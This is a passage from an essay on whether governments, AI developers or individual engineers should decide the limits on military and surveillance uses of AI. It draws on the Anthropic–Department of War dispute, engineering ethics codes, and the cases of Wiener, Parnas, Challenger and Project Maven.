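The government's lawyers are usually the first people to decide whether a proposed use is lawful, and in secret work they may be the only ones for years. Even Thompson concedes that the National Security Agency has been "aggressive and creative" in interpreting surveillance law. One statute let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and for years the agency relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had accepted that reading after hearing only from the government. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, leaked documents about the programme. Two years later a federal appeals court in New York held that the statute did not authorise the bulk collection. Though he criticises Anthropic, Thompson writes that one might have hoped for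 the telephone companies to take a similar stand.

OpenAI's contract raises a similar difficulty, because it prohibits the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department writes its own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and people can disagree about how much is appropriate. OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen its terms. But in the passages OpenAI published, only the weapons directive has a version date, and the sentence that includes the date is about testing rather than human control.

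Defenders of the government's position can point out that the courts do check the executive. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the evidence behind one designation "slim" and set that designation aside. The D.C. Circuit upheld the other, though Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the government had read the statute too broadly. The government had to defend both designations in court and lost one case, which is roughly how supporters of this view think an elected government should be held accountable.

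But Anthropic could sue because the department had told it about the designations. A person whose data an agency has secretly analysed normally does not know there is anything to challenge. Courts are also cautious in wartime. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to avoiding judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict than to one company's financial loss.

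A better reply is that suppliers also interpret their own rules. Anthropic would have had to decide what counted as "mass" surveillance, and no voter could remove the people who decided. But an agency that reads its legal powers too broadly is more dangerous than a developer that reads its policy too strictly. The developer's mistake costs the government the use of one product, which it may have to replace, while the agency's can cost people their privacy or their lives before a court hears of it. For secret uses, "within the law" often means within the executive's own view of the law. A government that wants suppliers to accept the phrase should be willing to let someone outside the operating agency examine what the agency does.

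### Uses that lawmakers did not foresee

Even when read honestly, the law may not address a new problem. Amodei worried that AI can assemble scattered records, each fairly harmless, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and do this for a whole population. The ACLU's brief supporting Anthropic (2026) discussed the danger of applying AI to the government's huge collections of data. In the past, the labour of reading such records kept most people safe, so legislators had little need to prohibit something that no agency had the resources to do.

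Thompson shares the worry. He calls AI a "friction solvent" because it removes practical obstacles that people had mistaken for legal safeguards. He argues that Congress should pass new laws and strengthen oversight, since letting an unelected executive fill the gap would lead to something more despotic. Amodei does not dispute that the decision ultimately belongs to Congress. In remarks that Compact quotes, he said that Anthropic "is not a democratically elected body" and that Congress needed to act, but added that Congress "doesn't move fast".

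The disagreement is therefore about who should decide until the legislature updates the law. A defender of elected government would let the executive decide, because voters can replace it, whereas a company that once claims the right to correct outdated laws may never give it up. But the executive's claim is weak here even on its own terms, because officials get their authority from decisions the legislature has made, and the legislature made no decision about a power it did not know would exist. Mass surveillance might also help a government intimidate its opponents, which would damage the elections that are supposed to correct its mistakes.

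This objection applies better to surveillance than to weapons. Amodei's main complaint about autonomous weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough, and officials can judge that if they have the test results. While Congress considers surveillance, a cautious developer can decline to help with it without claiming any general right to govern. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, trust neither side and want to renovate democratic structures instead, which is sensible but would be slow.

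### Clients that nobody elected

A private hospital group that wants a safeguard removed cannot claim authority from voters. It may have a contract that entitles it to the change, and it may know its patients' needs better than the developer does. Its doctors also need dependable tools as much as commanders do. These are respectable grounds, but they come from consent and better judgment, not from election. A bank that insists on an "all lawful uses" clause is bargaining for a commercial advantage, and the developer owes it no special deference.

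Some clients can claim an elected government's authority only within limits. A contractor carrying out a department's instructions can rely on the department's authority for that work, but not for the contractor's other business. Another country's ministry may answer to that country's voters, but those voters do not choose on behalf of an American developer.

The public agency that runs the electricity grid has a better claim than any of these. If its operators want to drop the 5,000-home limit and no law forbids it, this view would let the agency insist on the change or switch to another developer. But its officials can hardly judge the risk on the public's behalf when they have not seen the engineer's storm simulations. The agency's democratic mandate gives it a stronger claim to see those results than to have the limit removed.

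## The view that a developer may set limits on what it supplies

A developer that refuses a government's request can make at least three arguments: that its model is not fit for the work, that nobody has to sell on the buyer's terms, or that the work is wrong. Defenders of Anthropic often don't distinguish these arguments, but each covers different refusals, and an objection that defeats one may not defeat the others.

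Anthropic has also blurred the distinction between objecting to a use because the model is unreliable and objecting to the use itself. In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argued that Claude was "not safe" for either of the two uses it had ruled out. But its complaint about surveillance, that the law has not kept up with AI, would apply even if Claude made no mistakes.

### Fitness for the work

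A developer usually knows better than anyone how its model fails, and it should not sell the model for work that the model cannot do. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, used this argument against fully autonomous weapons. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too, but he said that today's systems were "simply not reliable enough". He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

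A seller with doubts about a product can often just warn the buyer. A hospital, for example, may decide for itself whether to use a mediocre model to summarise its meetings. But warning the buyer is not enough when the people at risk have no say in the purchase, like civilians near a target. The developer would then be knowingly helping to impose a danger on people who are unaware of it.

The fitness argument supports limits only on uses for which a model is unfit. If a model misidentifies targets but plans supply routes well, the developer has a reason to keep it out of targeting but not out of logistics.

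The argument from error also lapses once the model becomes good enough. A brief by fourteen scholars in support of Anthropic (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026) mentions a possible standard, which is that Waymo expects its self-driving cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. If independent tests showed that a model misidentified targets a tenth as often as trained soldiers do, the argument would favour using the model, because refusing would leave the work to people who make more mistakes. Amodei's second condition was that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today", but somebody could build those as well. A developer that relies on fitness alone should therefore tell the client what test result would change its mind. Otherwise the client may reasonably suspect that the developer will never agree.

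This argument gives little support to Anthropic's limit on surveillance. A more accurate model would be less likely to gather more than its user intended, but it would be even better at piecing together scattered records, which worried Amodei more.

### Freedom to decline the buyer's terms

Four trade associations gave the freedom-of-contract argument a basis in procurement law. According to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), Congress has required federal agencies for over thirty years to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable, to save the government the cost and delay of developing and testing its own. These purchases traditionally use commercial terms, and the agency adds only clauses that the law requires or that fit normal commercial practice. On this account, Anthropic was selling in the way Congress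 had encouraged, and the department was asking for something unusual.

The associations have an interest in the outcome, since many of their members sell software to the department on commercial terms. The statutes also set a preference for how agencies should buy, but they do not oblige an agency to accept any particular restriction. Claude Gov's special training and looser usage policy set it apart from ordinary commercial products.

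The moral argument does not depend on the statutes. Nobody is obliged to sell to a stranger, so a developer may decline a sale because the price is too low or because it fears for its reputation. It does not have to be right about weapons or surveillance to refuse. Freedom of contract is therefore the broadest of the three arguments, but it is also the least informative, because it shows only that the client has no grounds for complaint, not whether the refusal is wise.

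The client has the same freedom. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which backed Anthropic on free-market grounds, conceded that the government may choose not to contract with companies that cannot fulfil its terms. Amodei called the choice of contractors the department's "prerogative", and Anthropic's lawyers wrote that if the two sides could not agree on how to work together, "they should not work together."

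A developer gives up much of this freedom when it signs a contract. The developer of the grid system promised to make reasonable modifications on request, so it can no longer refuse one merely because it prefers to. To keep the 5,000-home limit, it has to argue that removing the limit is unreasonable or that its usage policy takes precedence over the promise. Freedom of contract also does not excuse a developer that secretly trains a model to fail at a task the contract permits, or that withdraws without the agreed notice.

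The freedom to set limits is also worth little if a company that refuses loses far more than the sale. Seventeen former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit in October 2026 to reconsider its ruling against Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

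Someone can oppose the designation without believing that developers should set limits at all. Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) makes a narrower case, which even someone who thinks Anthropic should have accepted the "all lawful uses" clause could support. The foundation, a think tank that filed with several co-signatories, argued that Congress had set steps for excluding a supplier, including a finding that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and that the record did not show the department had followed them. It urged the court to rule in a way that "preserves lawful Pentagon power".

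### Declining to take part in a wrong

A person who knowingly helps with something wrong shares responsibility for it, even if it is legal and someone else ordered it. The conscience argument extends this principle to companies. Amodei relied on this argument in objecting to surveillance, which he called "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal.

The theologians rely on it for weapons as well, and they go further than Anthropic. Better test results would remove Amodei's objection, but the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists would oppose a weapon that itself decides to use force "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". In Catholic teaching on just war, a person must judge whether each use of force is proportionate to its military purpose and respects the immunity of non-combatants. The theologians hold that these judgments take practical wisdom and are "not mere pattern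 matching", so a weapon that makes the decision itself can never meet the conditions.

Someone outside this tradition might accept that a human must judge and still doubt the conclusion, because an officer who decides where an autonomous weapon may operate, for how long and against what has arguably made the judgment in advance. The theologians require a *particular* judgment about the force being used, which a general instruction given hours earlier may not supply. The two sides disagree about how far ahead of an attack a person can responsibly decide on it, and measuring accuracy will not settle that disagreement.

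On surveillance, the brief appeals to human dignity and to *subsidiarity*, the principle that the most local competent body should handle a matter. Mass surveillance moves the power to monitor and judge people from those who know them to a remote central authority. The theologians accept that privacy is not an absolute right, so they too would have to say what monitoring is permissible.

It can make sense to speak of a company's conscience, even though a company feels no guilt and a new chief executive can quickly reverse its principles. Its managers and owners are people who would be taking part in whatever the company objects to, and a company can adopt a purpose that others rely on when they join it or invest in it. Anthropic, for example, is a public-benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that intend to produce a public benefit as well as a profit. US courts have sometimes accepted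 objections of conscience from companies. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), the Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse on religious grounds to pay for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance.

The client can test a claim about reliability but cannot easily test sincerity. A company's willingness to give up business is some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic lost its agreement with the department, and by its own account it had earlier forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. However, Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted against the company. Anthropic could not have counted on that, but a principled refusal can evidently be good for business.

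Consistency is a better test of a developer's limits. Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) summarises a brief that four organisations filed in support of neither side. They argued that Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous warfare fails to account for the danger that semi-autonomous AI poses to civilians. If an officer has a few seconds to approve a target that Claude has chosen, a developer that objects to wrongful killing needs to explain why the officer's approval makes so much difference. Anthropic can fairly answer that a human may catch the model's errors, but that is again an argument about whether the model is fit for the task.

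A right to refuse on grounds of conscience also protects people whose moral views are mistaken. A developer whose founders opposed vaccination could cite it when turning down a public health agency. Defenders of the argument probably have to accept this, because if developers could refuse only when they were correct, the client would be left to decide who was correct. Defenders can reasonably ask every objector to refuse openly and leave the client free to go to someone else. Amodei met both conditions when he refused in public and offered to help the department change suppliers.

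### How usage policies have changed since 2024

Developers' published limits on military work have mostly loosened. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its service to develop weapons.

Google went further in February 2025, when it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge was part of the AI principles it had published in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract. Google justified the removal by saying that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, which democracies ought to win. The new principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights.

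Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, but in negotiations it relaxed the policy for Claude Gov and was later willing to drop most of the remaining restrictions. The department's demand for "all lawful uses" also pushed other suppliers toward looser terms.

These changes are easy to defend on grounds of fitness, because models have improved, and of contract, because a company may change its terms for new sales whenever it likes. They are harder to defend on grounds of conscience. If Google once thought it wrong to build weapons, it either concluded that it had been mistaken or decided that something else mattered more, and competition is a reason of the second kind. The public should not treat a published policy as a lasting safeguard, because the company that wrote it can delete it.

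### Executives whom nobody elected

Many people object that a developer with a widely used model makes public policy when it sets limits, and that nobody elected its executives to do so. O'Neill of the America First Policy Institute adds that Anthropic caused the problem itself by choosing to build a "world-changing technology", selling it to the military and marketing itself as indispensable. She argues that a company that does this cannot then decide when the country may use the technology in its own defence.

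The objection has little force against a refusal on grounds of fitness. An engineer who refuses to certify a bridge is not making transport policy, even if the town badly wants the bridge. The objection is much stronger against a refusal on grounds of conscience, because a chief executive who refuses to supply a system over a personal view of surveillance has more say on the question than other citizens, who get one vote each.

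The objection also applies to companies that remove limits. Google's executives were no more accountable to voters when they dropped the weapons pledge than when they adopted it. A critic could answer that dropping a limit returns the decision to elected officials, but that is true only when the customer is a democratic government.

Developers usually reply that they are only declining to supply something, and that the client can buy it elsewhere. The strength of this reply depends on who else is selling. In February 2026 it was fairly weak. Amodei said that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, and defence leaders knew how much they depended on the company. A developer cannot comfortably claim both that its product is essential to current missions and that the client can buy elsewhere.

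The reply soon became stronger. By 1 May, about nine weeks after the break, the department had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. The eight companies may be supplying different things, so they may not all offer rival models. But the department could no longer say that one developer's refusal left it without an alternative.

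Switching to another supplier is still difficult. TechNet and the other associations reported that contractors had used Claude to write code at every level of their products, and often could not tell which lines it had written. Many of their members had found no viable substitute for Claude in some of their work, and in some cases a replacement would take at least six months to develop. The associations were describing the harm done by the department's ban, but the same facts show that buying elsewhere is harder than it sounds.

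However, most of that cost came from removing Claude from everything. Anthropic had refused only two uses, so the department could in principle have kept Claude for the work it already did and bought a different model for autonomous weapons. A client that drops a supplier entirely because it refuses some uses is partly responsible for the cost of switching.

### If every supplier set the same limit

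If all eight companies and Anthropic refused to let their models direct autonomous weapons, the department could not buy the capability from any of them. A few boards of directors would then have imposed a restriction that normally takes a law. Refusal by all of them is plausible, since OpenAI already lists such weapons among the uses it will not support.

If each company had tested its own model and found it unfit, their agreement would be good evidence that the limit was right, just as a town would have reason to worry about a bridge that no engineer would certify.

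If the companies refused for commercial reasons, or by agreement among themselves, they could not rely on freedom of contract in the same way. That argument is most persuasive when the buyer has alternatives. The common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers, and one explanation is that a traveller turned away from the only inn on the road had nowhere else to sleep. A group of suppliers that together control something the public needs is in a similar position to that inn, and the legislature would have a good case for regulating them.

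Conscience is the most difficult case. An act does not become right because everyone else has refused to do it, so a company does not acquire a duty to help just by being the last one asked. But professions that respect conscientious objection often make an exception for emergencies. Medical codes, for example, commonly expect a doctor to treat a patient in urgent danger when no colleague is available. A government under attack might claim this exception for an autonomous system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than any crew could. It would have trouble claiming it for mass surveillance of its own citizens, because there is usually time to debate that first.

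A government also has options that the stranded traveller lacks. It can train its own model, pay a company to build one, or ask the legislature for power to compel supply. These options are slow and expensive, and the delay could matter in a war. But if the legislature had to vote on compelling companies to support autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, elected representatives would decide in public. People who object to unelected executives making this decision should prefer such a vote to a clause in a procurement contract.

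## The view that an engineer's duty to the public comes first

The agency that runs the electricity grid and the company that built its model could agree to remove the 5,000-home limit. According to a view with a long history in engineering, the engineer who ran the storm simulations could still be right to refuse, because she owes a duty to the people who might lose their power. Her employer and the agency can't release her from that duty because she doesn't owe it to them.

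Engineers owe the public this duty because the public depends on them. People who drive over a bridge cannot inspect the welds, so they rely on the engineers who can. The town that wants a cheap bridge and the firm that wants the contract both have reasons to accept a risk that other people will bear. If either could waive the engineer's duty, the public would lose its protection in the cases where it most needed it.

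The duty is narrower than the right of conscience that some people claim for companies. It mainly concerns danger, and the engineer should speak up before refusing anything.

### What three codes tell an engineer to do

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) tells engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". The code of IEEE, an international body for electrical and electronic engineers, uses the same words. NSPE also expects engineers to serve each employer or client faithfully, but "paramount" means that the duty to the public comes first when the two conflict.

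The NSPE code covers two such conflicts. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate", but this rule does not require her to stop work. A separate rule forbids her to complete, sign or seal plans that do not conform to applicable engineering standards. If the client or employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. The duty to withdraw therefore applies only where there is an applicable engineering standard, and AI has few settled standards.

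The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, relies more on personal judgment. The ACM (2018) code makes a professional's own ethical judgment "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". It also asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as people use it, or not deploy it. If misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system.

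These rules cover Anthropic's two limits unevenly. IEEE asks its members to protect privacy, and ACM says its members should use personal information only for legitimate ends, but neither says whether a lawful surveillance programme is legitimate. On weapons, ACM accepts that the harm a system causes may be intended, and requires those responsible to ensure that it is ethically justified. It also counts "all people" as stakeholders, which would include civilians in an enemy country. NSPE refers only to "the public" without saying whose public it means.

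Taken together, the codes give an engineer roughly this procedure:

1. Check that she is competent to judge the danger and has evidence for it. ACM warns that misguided reports can themselves do harm.
2. Tell her employer everything relevant, including any belief that the project will fail.
3. If her managers overrule her and life or property is at risk, notify the client and any authority with power over the matter.
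4. Refuse to complete or approve work that violates an applicable standard. On ACM's rule, she may also decline an assignment that she judges unethical.
5. If they insist on substandard work, notify the authorities and leave the project.
6. Throughout, disclose confidential information only as far as the law or the code allows. ACM permits disclosure to "appropriate authorities" when the information is evidence of a violation.

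The codes leave her some hard decisions about the first and third steps. In one NSPE ethics board case, an engineer left information out of his report at the client's request and told no public agency. The board thought he had acted reasonably because he had only "general surmise and speculation" about the cause of the problem. The grid engineer has stronger evidence, because she has test results. In another NSPE case, an engineer believed that a building might collapse, though not imminently. He told his client and telephoned the county building official, who did not call back, and the rule about "such other authority" does not specify how many more calls he must make.

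No professional code lets an engineer pretend to remove a safeguard. The NSPE code forbids deceptive acts, and the ACM code requires full disclosure of a system's limitations, so an engineer who obstructs a project must do so openly.

### What a licence adds

US states license engineers, and for many kinds of construction a licensed engineer must put a personal seal on the plans before a public authority will accept them. The seal shows that she takes professional responsibility for the design. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) forbids her to sign a plan that she did not prepare or direct, so a manager cannot just hand her a finished drawing to approve. A state board can take away her licence if she seals dangerous work.

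The seal makes an engineer's refusal harder to get around. If she will not approve a bridge, an unlicensed manager cannot sign instead. The firm has to find another licensed engineer, who works under the same rules and could also lose their licence.

Most AI engineers have no licence and don't need one. Parnas (1994), in *Professional responsibilities of software engineers*, noted that people often entered the field without an engineering education or registration. US licensing boards later offered an examination in software engineering, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 candidates had taken it. ACM can discipline its members, but nobody needs to be a member to train a model. The grid engineer's company can therefore give her task to a colleague if she refuses it.

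### Norbert Wiener withholds a paper

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on military problems during the Second World War. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company, whom Triclot identifies as a Boeing engineer, asked him for a copy of a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947.

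Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that scientists' custom of sharing information with anyone who seriously sought it was no longer necessarily innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He expected that any weapon would be used once its details became known, and he thought guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately. He said he did not expect to publish future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

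The same month, according to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*, Wiener cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was funding it, and his cancellation made national news.

Wiener admitted that his refusal would not stop anyone. The paper belonged to a government organisation, and the company could ask for it there, so he was protesting only "pro forma". *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an article in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited utility. Wiener drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions if they received similar requests.

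Wiener's prediction about missiles was also too sweeping. Later guided missiles killed civilians, but armies also used them to hit a single vehicle or building with less surrounding damage than earlier bombs would have caused. Wiener knew the mathematics of control as well as anyone, but that did not make him an expert on how armies would use it. His case is therefore a better example of personal conscience than of an engineer's special duty.

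### David Parnas and the missile-defence software

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics nicknamed Star Wars, would have used sensors and weapons, some of them in space, to shoot down missiles in flight. Computers would have had to coordinate the sensors and weapons.

The programme's office asked nine scientists to advise it on the computing, at $1,000 a day. One was David Parnas, a computer scientist who had helped the US Navy write software for a fighter-bomber. He attended the panel's first meeting and resigned on 28 June 1985 (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, explaining why nobody could trust the software.

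Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by contrasting software with most older machinery. A traditional analogue machine can be described by continuous functions, so a small change in its input causes a small change in its output. An engineer who keeps the parts within their normal range can rule out surprises. Software moves between a huge number of distinct states, and a tiny change can send it into one that nobody has examined. Computer chips also have many states, but they repeat the same small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively, while software has little such repetition.

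Programmers usually make up for this by testing a system under realistic conditions and then repairing it in use. During the Vietnam War, they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried military computers. Parnas argued that a missile defence would not allow this:

- The software would have to recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics nobody could know before the attack, and an enemy could change them on the day.
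- The attack might destroy some of the computers, sensors and communication links, and nobody could predict which.
- The calculations would have strict deadlines, but engineers could not work out the heaviest load in advance.
- The whole system would be much larger than any built before, and different groups would keep changing its parts.
- Nobody could test it realistically before a nuclear war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to fix it.

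He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might have worked the first time, but nobody could have known that it would, so a government that relied on it would have been gambling.

Commander James Offutt of the programme's office replied that current methods would probably be unreliable, but that the office had asked the panel to look for better ones. He thought simulations could provide realistic tests. His reply is a fair defence of doing the research, but it does not answer Parnas's worry about relying on the result, because a simulation contains only the decoys and failures its designers thought of. The grid engineer's simulations have the same weakness. However, the electricity agency could run the model through a real winter with the limit on and record what it would have done without the limit, which nobody could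 do with a nuclear attack.

Parnas had told the office that it would find experts who disagreed with him, and it did. The panel continued without him and reported that the software would be feasible if the system were designed to be more decentralised. In December 1985 Parnas told a congressional committee that "we cannot trust it" (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). The United States never built the shield Reagan had described, but cost, physics and the end of the Cold War also counted against it, so it is hard to say how much difference the resignation made.

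Parnas's essays gave Congress and the public a detailed argument that other specialists could check. He had no objection to weapons in general when he wrote them, and he kept politics out of them. His view had changed by the time of *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), where he said that he wanted no more contracts with the US military because it would probably misuse even reasonable weapons. The technical case does not depend on his motives, though a critic might suspect that politics had driven him from the start. Parnas had met scientists who privately doubted the programme but supported it because it was "good for my laboratory". If a project pays most of the people competent to judge it, an insider who leaves and publishes his reasons is especially useful.

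### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and a pair of rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint. When the fuel ignited, the pressure made the casing bulge and opened the joint slightly. The rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for NASA's space shuttle, learned that the weather would be below freezing before *Challenger*'s launch the next day. They arranged a teleconference with 34 participants at three sites, according to TU Delft's *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the lowest joint temperature on any previous flight. That flight had the worst leakage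 past the rings that sealed the booster joints.

The engineers' evidence was incomplete, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight in warm weather. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, had argued the engineers' case and was the last of the four managers to hold out. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* quotes his superior, Jerald Mason, as telling him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund gave way and Thiokol approved the launch. Alan McDonald, whom Texas A&M University (2017) lists as director of Thiokol's rocket motor project, was at the launch site and refused to sign the approval, so another manager signed it in Utah. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all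 seven people aboard.

The philosopher Michael Davis argued that Lund, although a manager, should not have done as Mason told him. Managers have to weigh a risk against the customer's wishes and the company's future, but Davis said the company employed Lund as vice-president for engineering so that someone in the room would judge as an engineer. If Lund judged as a manager, nobody with a vote was judging as an engineer.

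Davis based Lund's duty on the engineering profession's code of ethics rather than on his private conscience. Byrne (2000), in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, reports that Davis defined a profession as an organised group of practitioners who limit their own conduct by such a code. On his theory, the code is an agreement among engineers that solves a problem none of them could solve alone. Most engineers would rather do safe work, but one who resists an order to cut corners may lose her job to someone who does not, so each has a reason to give in. If they all follow the same code, each can say "no engineer would approve this" and have a good chance of being right. Everyone who practises as an engineer benefits from this protection, so it would be unfair to accept it and then break the code when following it becomes inconvenient. The textbook *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis)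 has a chapter on the subject, "Why Obey Your Profession's Code?"

Davis's theory explains why Lund was still bound by his duties as an engineer when his superior asked him to stop acting as one. It fits AI companies less well, because many of their technical staff call themselves researchers and have never joined a profession or relied on its code. ACM addresses its code to "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but a society cannot make people part of an agreement by declaring that they are. These staff may still owe the public a duty because people depend on them, but they lack the mutual protection that Davis thought made such a duty reasonable to bear.

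*Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* describes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's finding that engineers and managers gradually came to treat O-ring damage as an acceptable risk after seeing it on earlier flights that landed safely. The engineers had helped to approve those flights. Vaughan therefore rejects the usual account of the launch, in which schedule was put ahead of safety. A duty to speak up the night before the launch is of little use if people have spent years learning to regard the warning signs as normal.

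The warning also stopped too low in the hierarchy. The engineers had told their client, but the senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, and neither did the astronauts. In the third step of the procedure, it is therefore very important that the engineer reach someone above the person who overruled her.

### Protests and resignations at AI companies

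In 2018 employees at Google learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google said the work was for non-offensive purposes. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 eventually signed, roughly 5% of the staff at Google's parent company, and about a dozen people resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published the AI principles that contained its pledge on weapons.

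The employees won most of what they had asked for from Google, but the Defense Department continued Project Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir. Google's pledge stood until 2025, so the petition changed what Google would do for about seven years, which is more than Wiener achieved with his letter. The petition had many signatories, and Google needed to keep them as employees.

The Google employees' objection was different from Boisjoly's. They thought Google should stay out of war, which is a moral and political judgment that any citizen could make. They did not claim to have found a fault in the image software, and most of them had probably not worked on it.

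Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War, filing a brief in Washington on 13 March 2026. They filed as individuals, which fits ACM's rule against speaking for an organisation without its authorisation. It was unusual for them to defend a competitor against a department that was their own employers' customer, but they did not refuse any work. Anthropic lost in the appeals court anyway, and so many other briefs supported it that nobody can isolate the effect of this one.

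Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, went further and resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the department. She accepted that AI has a role in national security but objected that OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI had added terms on surveillance to the agreement before she resigned, and it kept the agreement after she left.

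### Engineers whom nobody elected

Anyone troubled that a few executives can decide what a government may do with AI should be at least as troubled by a single engineer deciding it, because she is also unelected and, unlike the executives, does not answer to shareholders.

Some defenders of the duty invite this objection. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly, who became a well-known speaker on ethics after the disaster, endorsed an engineer's 1967 remark that certain responsibilities cannot be left to "the technical illiterates". If the remark means engineers should make the decision themselves, it is an example of the expert/boss fallacy, which is to treat superior knowledge as a right to decide.

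The codes mostly ask engineers for something more modest, which is to warn a client or a regulator about a danger. A warning gives them the information to decide well, and this strengthens democratic control even if the officials then accept the risk.

An engineer who refuses to do the work claims a little more, but she withholds only her own labour. The objection is strongest when an engineer uses a special position to block a project, for example by quietly disabling a feature or by leaving when only she can finish a vital system. It also has some force against ACM's rule that her own ethical judgment is the final guide, because that rule, like a company's right of conscience, protects a foolish refusal as much as a wise one. But one engineer's mistaken refusal usually does less damage than a company's, because her employer can assign someone else.

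### If someone else will do it

But refusing seems to achieve little if the company can assign someone else. Wiener conceded this about his own refusal, and Project Maven went ahead without Google. The replacement may also be worse. A careful engineer who leaves the grid project takes her knowledge of the sensor fault with her, and her successor may never run the storm simulations.

Davis's theory partly answers this problem, because a code that everyone follows makes it harder to find a willing replacement for an engineer who refuses. This works for licensed engineers and may work to a lesser extent at AI companies, where few people can train a leading model and competitors are eager to hire them. The Google petition succeeded partly for this reason.

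A refusal can also matter because it prompts people to reexamine the work being refused. Parnas was easy to replace, but his critics still had to respond to his essays. If an engineer leaves without publicly explaining why, the company loses a worker but the public doesn't learn about the engineer's concerns.

At other times she should stay. If the company will probably make the change anyway, she may do more good by working on it while insisting on tests and recording her objections. The codes allow this as long as the work meets applicable standards and she does not hide the danger. But this reasoning can become an excuse, since almost anyone can tell themselves that a successor would be worse. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what result would make her leave and telling her manager.

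### Risks to dissenters and California's SB 53

Wiener was a professor, and so was Parnas when he resigned. Parnas expected to lose all his military contracts for speaking out, but did not. Engineers who depend on one employer have more to fear. After Boisjoly and McDonald testified about the *Challenger* decision, Thiokol reassigned them. McDonald got a senior position back after members of Congress intervened, but Boisjoly left the company. In a case before NSPE's ethics board, a supervisor fired an engineer for insubordination after the engineer took his concerns about a product to senior management. By the protesters' count, Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins at its offices and other protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

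An ethics code is hard to follow if it requires courage but offers no protection. IEEE forbids its members to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation, but a manager who ignores the rule risks little more than losing IEEE membership.

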